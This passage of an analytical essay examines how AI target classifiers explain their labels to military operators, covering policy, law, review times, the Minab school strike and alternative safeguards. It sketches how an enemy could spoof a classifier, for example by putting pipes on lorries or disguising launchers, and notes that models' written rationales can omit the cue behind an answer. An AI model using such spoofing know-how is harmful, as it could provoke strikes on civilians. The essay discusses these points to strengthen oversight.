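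The officer then switches on two cameras that can turn and zoom, and the system points one at each event. Meanwhile the vehicle turns towards the camp, and its image on the screen blinks red until the officer clicks on it. The cameras show children playing in the east and armed people on a truck in the south. The software recommends asking the local police to lead the children away and taking stronger measures against the truck. The officer can wait for the software's recommendations or act before they appear, and can use information that the software lacks, such as a radio call from a scout.

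Here the explanation's main use is to direct the officer to a better sensor. The message about distance doesn't depend on the scores. If the software had given digging a score of 95%, the people would still have been too far away, and the officer would still have had a reason to turn the camera. The second camera went to the vehicle even though the software had reported no uncertainty about it.

This remedy needs a camera within range, which a camp has but satellite analysts usually lack. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB have not tested this display with users either, and the scenario contains only two events. With twenty groups around the camp and two cameras, the officer would have to choose which groups to check. Checking the least confident classifications first would direct the cameras away from confident errors.

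### Procedures once the system is in use

Having operators classify the object before they see the AI's label can give some protection against a wrong label, because it cannot shape their first impression. Kahn and colleagues used this order with the West Point cadets, who mostly kept their right answers when wrong advice followed. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order contributed.

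Asking the operator for an unaided answer every time would be too slow for a targeting cell. A unit could ask only when a label might lead to a strike. If that is one label in 20 and each unaided look takes 20 seconds, this adds an average of one second per label. The unit would also need to ask about some ordinary vehicles, or the operator could infer from the request that the software had found something military.

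Designers also have to choose whether explanations open on request or automatically. Opening them on request keeps the screen clear, and the camp display does this for its detailed windows. But people ask for reasons when they already doubt a label. An operator who has no suspicion about the lorry will not open the window that mentions the pipe, so warnings from the record should appear automatically.

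The UK Ministry of Defence directive recommends that projects identify other sources of information wherever AI advises an operator, and record where each source comes from. It also recommends that a specialist check the output when AI supports an important or risky decision. Neither is a requirement, and the directive doesn't specify how independent a source must be to serve as a second opinion.

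Training can use the record directly. The directive calls for practice on a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases that strain the operator and the software. A trainer could show operators both real launchers and lorries carrying pipes, all labelled "launcher", let them accept or reject each label, and then tell them what the object was. At 72 seconds a case, 50 cases take an hour. The real launchers are needed because operators who saw only the classifier's failures would learn to reject every label.

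Operators' rejections can add to the record, as they did when soldiers noticed that an algorithm struggled with changes in the weather. A rejection is only one person's opinion, so someone has to check a sample against later evidence. Rejections also won't include launchers that the software never marked, so developers have to look for those in areas where it flagged nothing.

In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's draft provisions for the 2027 defence bill include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In Britain, the directive requires the military to monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet set out this duty in concrete terms. It warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

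### What official rules ask of explanations

In the UK directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement for projects and "should" marks good practice. This difference is important for error-prone features.

| Information | Strength | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions the AI is designed for | Must | Stakeholders such as risk owners and operators |
| Security vulnerabilities that remain after design | Must | The risk owner |
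| Failures that design cannot prevent | Must | The risk owner |
| Information that allows informed use of a model | Must | People who use, reuse or develop it |
| Known errors and weaknesses, as part of that information | Should | The same people |
| Explanations of outputs, with measures of uncertainty | Should | Each group of stakeholders, in a form it understands |

A record of error-prone features would fit well under "known errors and weaknesses". But the directive only recommends including these, and doesn't require anyone to show them to the operator at the moment of decision. A project could comply by giving the risk owner a thorough document and the operator only a label with a score.

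The directive says it may be impossible to explain a particular output in terms a person can understand, and places more emphasis on testing the system's overall performance. That supports keeping a record, because the error rates in it come from tests and can be measured without knowing why the classifier chose a particular label. A cover note describes the directive as an ideal that many projects cannot yet meet.

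American policy gives less guidance on what operators should see. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, as HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise them, call for an appropriate understanding of the technology and for transparent, auditable methods and documentation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires testing and a way for humans to intervene, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

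It is also unclear how far that directive covers the software that labels targets before anyone chooses a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software, from sensor feeds to target selection, as a weapon system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A classifier could meet all four requirements without showing an operator why it chose a label. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. It must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

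Other American documents have the same gap. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what such judgement involves.

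The incentives mostly favour speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a January memorandum. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the strategy treats speed as decisive and requires monthly figures on how fast priority projects reach users. A project that takes time to photograph 200 lorries will look worse on those figures, which would not show the errors it prevented.

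Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including performance standards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The framework could require background-only tests and a record of error-prone features for any classifier used in targeting.

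NATO's principles include explainability and traceability, along with values such as lawfulness and reliability, but are too general to determine what a display should show. None of the published American, British or NATO rules requires developers to tell operators which features mislead a classifier, though the UK directive comes close.

### The cost of writing weaknesses down

A record of error-prone features would also help an enemy who obtained it. Suppose a classifier normally misses 5% of missile launchers but 60% of those under a certain type of cover. It misses 10.5% overall if crews happen to use that cover on one launcher in ten, but 60% if they learn about the weakness and use the cover on every launcher.

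The entry about pipes is dangerous in a different way. An enemy could put pipes on cheap lorries to make its opponent waste missiles or to provoke a strike on civilians. If the enemy knew that operators had learned to distrust the label "launcher" on anything that looks like a lorry with a pipe, it could also disguise real launchers as such lorries and hope that the operators would dismiss them.

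Operators don't need the whole record. Warnings beside flagged targets help only with false alarms, so entries about missed threats can stay with developers and the planners who decide where to send a second sensor. The display can show a false-alarm entry only when the feature it describes is present, so a captured screen would reveal one weakness at a time.

Overly strict secrecy rules can keep operators from learning about a classifier's weaknesses. Under the UK Ministry of Defence directive, a model built from classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and combining data can raise it further. If the record of the model's weaknesses inherits that level, some operators may not have clearance to read it. The directive partly addresses this with a provision that projects should find another way to give people enough understanding when security prevents full openness.

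*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note by the law firm Wiley, suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if reports of the models' vulnerabilities circulate widely. A supplier that expects each recorded weakness to count against it when it bids for the next contract has little reason to look for more. Contracts could encourage testing by paying for it and by penalising suppliers for weaknesses they should have found but did not.

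Keeping a weakness secret also helps only for a limited time, because an enemy can watch which vehicles get struck and which do not, and change its camouflage accordingly. Meanwhile, operators who were never told about the weakness go on making the same mistake. Retraining the classifier is a better protection where it works, because it removes the weakness, although older versions may remain in service for some time.

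One compromise is to show the check but withhold the reason for it. The display would ask the operator to look for a lifting arm under the load, without mentioning pipes or the 60 errors in 200. A thief would learn less from it, but the operator would not know how much weight to give the answer. To measure the effect on operators, a test could give half of them the short prompt and half the full entry, then compare how many planted errors each group catches.

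## Is the operator's explanation the right safeguard?

Finding error-prone features and building warnings around them takes effort that armed forces could instead put into more training, a second sensor or a longer review. Some lawyers think commanders cannot properly act on a classifier's label without knowing the basis for it, while some philosophers think experience with the system matters more. Other critics worry about how little time operators have, or about errors that enter a targeting system before any classifier runs.

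### What the law asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, a rule known as *distinction*. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds a duty to take precautions. Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

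In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, uses these rules to argue for explanations. Sullivan accepts that AI may often tell targets from civilians more accurately than people do. But the law requires commanders to judge reasonably and honestly from the facts available to them. Sullivan argues that they can hardly verify a target without knowing what information produced the recommendation and how much weight each piece had.

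Knowing what information a label is based on is different from knowing how the classifier weighed it. If a classifier labels a lorry carrying a pipe as a launcher, a commander can learn from ordinary records that the label is based on one satellite image from 09:40. Finding out how much the pipe influenced the label requires a method for explaining classifiers, and those methods are imperfect. Officers don't always need them to verify a label. An officer who sends a drone to look at the lorry and sees a pipe knows it isn't a launcher, without learning anything about the classifier.

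Explanations matter more when no drone is available, because they may give the operator the only reason to doubt the classification. But a heat map covering the whole vehicle does little to verify the target, though it gives the commander something to cite afterwards. Article 57 more directly supports warnings about features the classifier tends to misidentify. If developers know that it mistakes pipes for canisters, and the display could easily warn about this, an armed force that omits the warning will struggle to argue that it did everything feasible.

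William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can replace an explanation. A system may get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and later make disastrous errors for the same reasons. The networks that recognised tanks partly by the ground around them show that this can happen. Boothby expects governments to demand more trustworthiness where errors are more serious. Legal reviews of new systems would set limits on their use, and commanders could assume that a system was lawful within those limits.

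On that view, commanders have to know the system's limits, and operators have to be able to tell when the vehicle in front of them falls outside those limits, but the law does not demand an explanation of every label. Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete for a classifier that has learned from images.

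### Familiarity instead of explanation

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people can trust a system without seeing how it works. Dog handlers cannot read a dog's mind, but they learn from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their vehicles. A wide range of tests can also show that a system is capable and reliable, without any explanations. Wood thinks explanations may even do harm, because one that users judge to be wrong can damage trust more than having none. Still, Wood thinks well-designed explanations could reduce some of the risks.

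Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, extend this to the decision whether to use a system at all. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and argue that a commander should normally avoid an opaque system and use one only when working without it would leave too little judgement for critical decisions. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, also argues that armed forces should shift their attention from the model's reliability to how well people and machines work together.

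A handler learns by finding out what the dog did, but operators often never find out what an object was. At 72 seconds per label, an operator reviews 400 labels in an eight-hour shift. If one label in 2,000 mistakes a lorry carrying a pipe for a launcher, the operator sees this error about once every five shifts. If the unit later learns the truth in one case out of ten, the operator finds out about one such error every 50 shifts. Operators can learn about the same error before their first shift from a test of the classifier on 200 lorries.

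Experience with an AI system also goes out of date faster than experience with a dog, which rarely changes much overnight. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, too soon for anyone to review each version fully. An operator who understands one version well could be badly wrong about the next.

Experience cannot help operators catch some errors because people cannot see them. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. No explanation is necessary because the mistake is visible in the video, but an operator could not use this kind of check to correct a label that depended on ground texture in a radar image.

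The case for familiarity seems to support reporting known error-prone features. A warning that the classifier labels 30% of lorries with pipes as launchers helps the operator predict what the classifier will do, without describing its inner workings. A good handler needs to make such predictions. Wood and Rebera come close to asking for this information, since they think that anyone who sets limits on a system's use must understand what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be.

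Their argument is more about where to put the information. Training could cover a few common errors, but nobody can remember hundreds of entries, so rare errors would still need a prompt on the screen. Wood's point about wrong explanations applies to those prompts too, since false warnings could make operators distrust the correct ones.

### Are people any easier to explain?

Human analysts also make mistakes for reasons they cannot explain. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but none of them gave the words as a reason. In another experiment, people chose which of two women in photographs was more attractive and then explained why. When the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, people noticed only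 25% of the time and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

Kovite, a military lawyer who also works for the American Red Cross, describes a case from Afghanistan in 2011. US soldiers thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one of them armed, and their commander authorised an air attack. The targets were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, which may have made them quicker to see a threat.

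Kovite concludes that software able to explain its decisions could be easier to correct than people are. This was a reasonable hope in 2019, but later tests found that AI models have a weakness similar to people's, because their written rationales often omitted the cue that had changed their answer. Kovite's comparison still matters because an armed force that stops using a classifier because it is opaque will go back to analysts who are also partly opaque.

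Boothby replies that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, while the cause of an AI system's error may be found too late or never. The psychology experiments weaken this reply, since people's accounts of their own errors may be false. A better reason to ask more of a classifier is that it repeats its errors. Twenty analysts looking at the same lorry may disagree about the pipe, but if they all use one classifier, they start from the same wrong label. The repetition also lets developers measure the fault by running the classifier on hundreds of lorries. They cannot easily test an analyst's intuition this way.

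One of Kovite's cases is a warning for designers. In 2015, US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. They had meant to strike a similar building nearby. Before the attack, a crew member on the aircraft asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This answer assumed that the crew was looking at the right building.

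A display can easily contain this same circular reasoning, though Kovite thinks a machine is unlikely to make the mistake. If the classifier has misread the pipe as a canister, the note "launcher, because canister present" justifies the label with that misreading. Asking the operator what the load is would at least give them a chance to catch the error.

### How much time is there?

Even an excellent explanation is useless to an operator who has no time to act on it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, addressed this problem on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. She told lawmakers that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge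 a recommendation, and that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, focused on how systems fail. In a statistical system, a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and investigators may not be able to work out why later. Chapa urged lawmakers to consider whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, and called for specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. An audit comes too late to help the operator who made the mistake, but it can help other operators avoid repeating it.

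Published strike rates give a rough idea of the time available. The average time per item is

time = (number of reviewers × time on duty) / number of items

The table applies this to three rates, assuming work around the clock. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials credited one AI system with finding over 100 targets a day in Gaza. The other two rates come from the US war with Iran. Armed forces do not publish how many people review targets or how many labels they reject for each target they approve, so the 20 reviewers and ten labels are assumptions.

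| Rate | One target at a time | 20 reviewers in parallel | 20 reviewers, ten labels per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in one day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The 86-second figure also appears in an essay on targeting in War on the Rocks. It would be the true review time only if a single person or team approved every target in turn and nobody had prepared any of them before the war. The time rises quickly with more reviewers and falls again with more labels per target. The strike rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people looked at each target.

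Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on every label. If looking at the image takes one minute and checking another source takes ten more, reviewers who average 2.9 minutes per label can check another source for 19% of labels. At 72 seconds per label, the pace that the XVIII Airborne Corps rehearses, they can do so for only 2%. Warnings about error-prone features and untested conditions can help them choose which labels to check against another source.

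The essay in War on the Rocks argues that armed forces cannot maintain both this pace and their present form of oversight, and should redesign oversight using AI. Software could serve as a permanent *red team*, testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The essay acknowledges that software may also narrow the options before a commander sees them, and that questioning its reasoning may use up the time it saves. Software that uses the same images and records as the system it checks will also tend to miss the same errors.

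Other proposals rely on the person. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". A House bill of July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That check could catch the error about the pipe if the other source were, say, a scout with a clear view of the lorry.

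### Errors outside the classifier

A source that involves no AI can also be wrong. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The Pentagon has not released its report, so most of what is known about its inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

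According to those officials, the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US records still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day of the war. Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes, when it had once taken hours.

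Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier report that targeting officials used roughly seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age should have shown the walls and the play markings, so either the images were older or someone overlooked those features.

The officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some people at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be true, because software can work as intended while its users rely on a check it does not perform. A display line such as "age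 of source records not checked" might have corrected the users' expectation. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that, since the strike, Palantir has added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, which Article 57 requires. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

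No public evidence indicates that a classifier mislabelled the school, so an explanation of image features would have had no classifier error to correct. If a classifier had labelled an old image "military compound", its heat map could have accurately shown which parts of the image led to that label, even though the compound no longer existed. The operator needed to know how old the entry was and whether newer images were available.

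The proposed rule about non-AI sources might not have helped either, because the outdated database entry seems to have been a non-AI source. A specialist in civilian harm might have looked for newer evidence, but Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised enough doubt to stop the strike.

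The September hearing opened with a different kind of error, one that explaining a label would not prevent. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, a US squad leader came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. The squad leader saw panic in one man's face and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. If a classifier had correctly labeled the gun and accurately explained the label, the men would only have looked more like a target.

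### Safeguards that ask less of the operator

Armed forces can prevent some misidentifications without relying on an operator to notice them. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Safeguard | Errors it can prevent | Errors it misses | Explanation the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only in tested conditions | New scenes, sensors and viewing angles | Faults within the tested conditions, such as the pipe | Why a label is missing |
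| No label when the classifier is unsure | Labels with low or close scores | Confident errors | What is unclear about the object |
| A recent source with a separate origin | Errors that the two sources don't share | Errors common to both | Which source avoids the suspected error |
| Slower approval | Errors that more checking would reveal | Errors that nobody thinks of checking for | What to check |

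Software can enforce some restrictions by itself. If developers have tested the classifier only up to 30°, the system can withhold a label from an image taken at 60°. Wood and Rebera suggest limits on place and time when commanders know little about a system. Automatic restrictions reduce the need for explanations during an operation, but developers still have to find out where the classifier works. A drawback is that a launcher in an untested valley gets no label.

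The benefit of withholding uncertain labels depends partly on how operators respond. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, 130 had low or close scores, and 40 of those were wrong. Withholding all 130 leaves 870 labels with 60 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7%. If operators catch half of all wrong labels, and people identify the 130 unlabelled objects correctly, withholding reduces the number of errors that get through from 50 to 30. But operators may check less carefully when they see fewer errors. If they caught only ten of the remaining 60, or 17%, 50 errors would get through, the same number as without withholding.

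A system can also withhold labels for reasons other than its confidence score. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that designers could program a weapon to engage a target only if the system's own explanation met certain criteria. A classifier could similarly withhold the label "launcher" unless a concept model had found both a canister and a lifting arm. The model might mistake the pipe on the lorry for a canister, but it probably wouldn't find a lifting arm. The rule would also withhold the label from a real launcher whose arm was out of sight. Operators wouldn't have to read the explanation, but it would have to be faithful for the rule to work.

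Slower approval is the safeguard that depends most on explanations. Under the same assumptions as before, doubling the time per label from 72 to 144 seconds would let reviewers check another source for 14% of labels instead of 2%. But without a warning that a label might be wrong, reviewers would have to choose that 14% by instinct or spend the extra time looking at the same misleading image. People can also die during the delay if the label is right and the launcher is about to fire.

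Data on how often past identifications were wrong would make it easier to choose among these safeguards. At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties include any involvement of AI. A review of identifications could use a random sample of strikes. If investigators examined 300 strikes chosen at random and found no misidentified target, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. To estimate how many launchers the system had missed, they would need a separate sample of objects that nobody struck.
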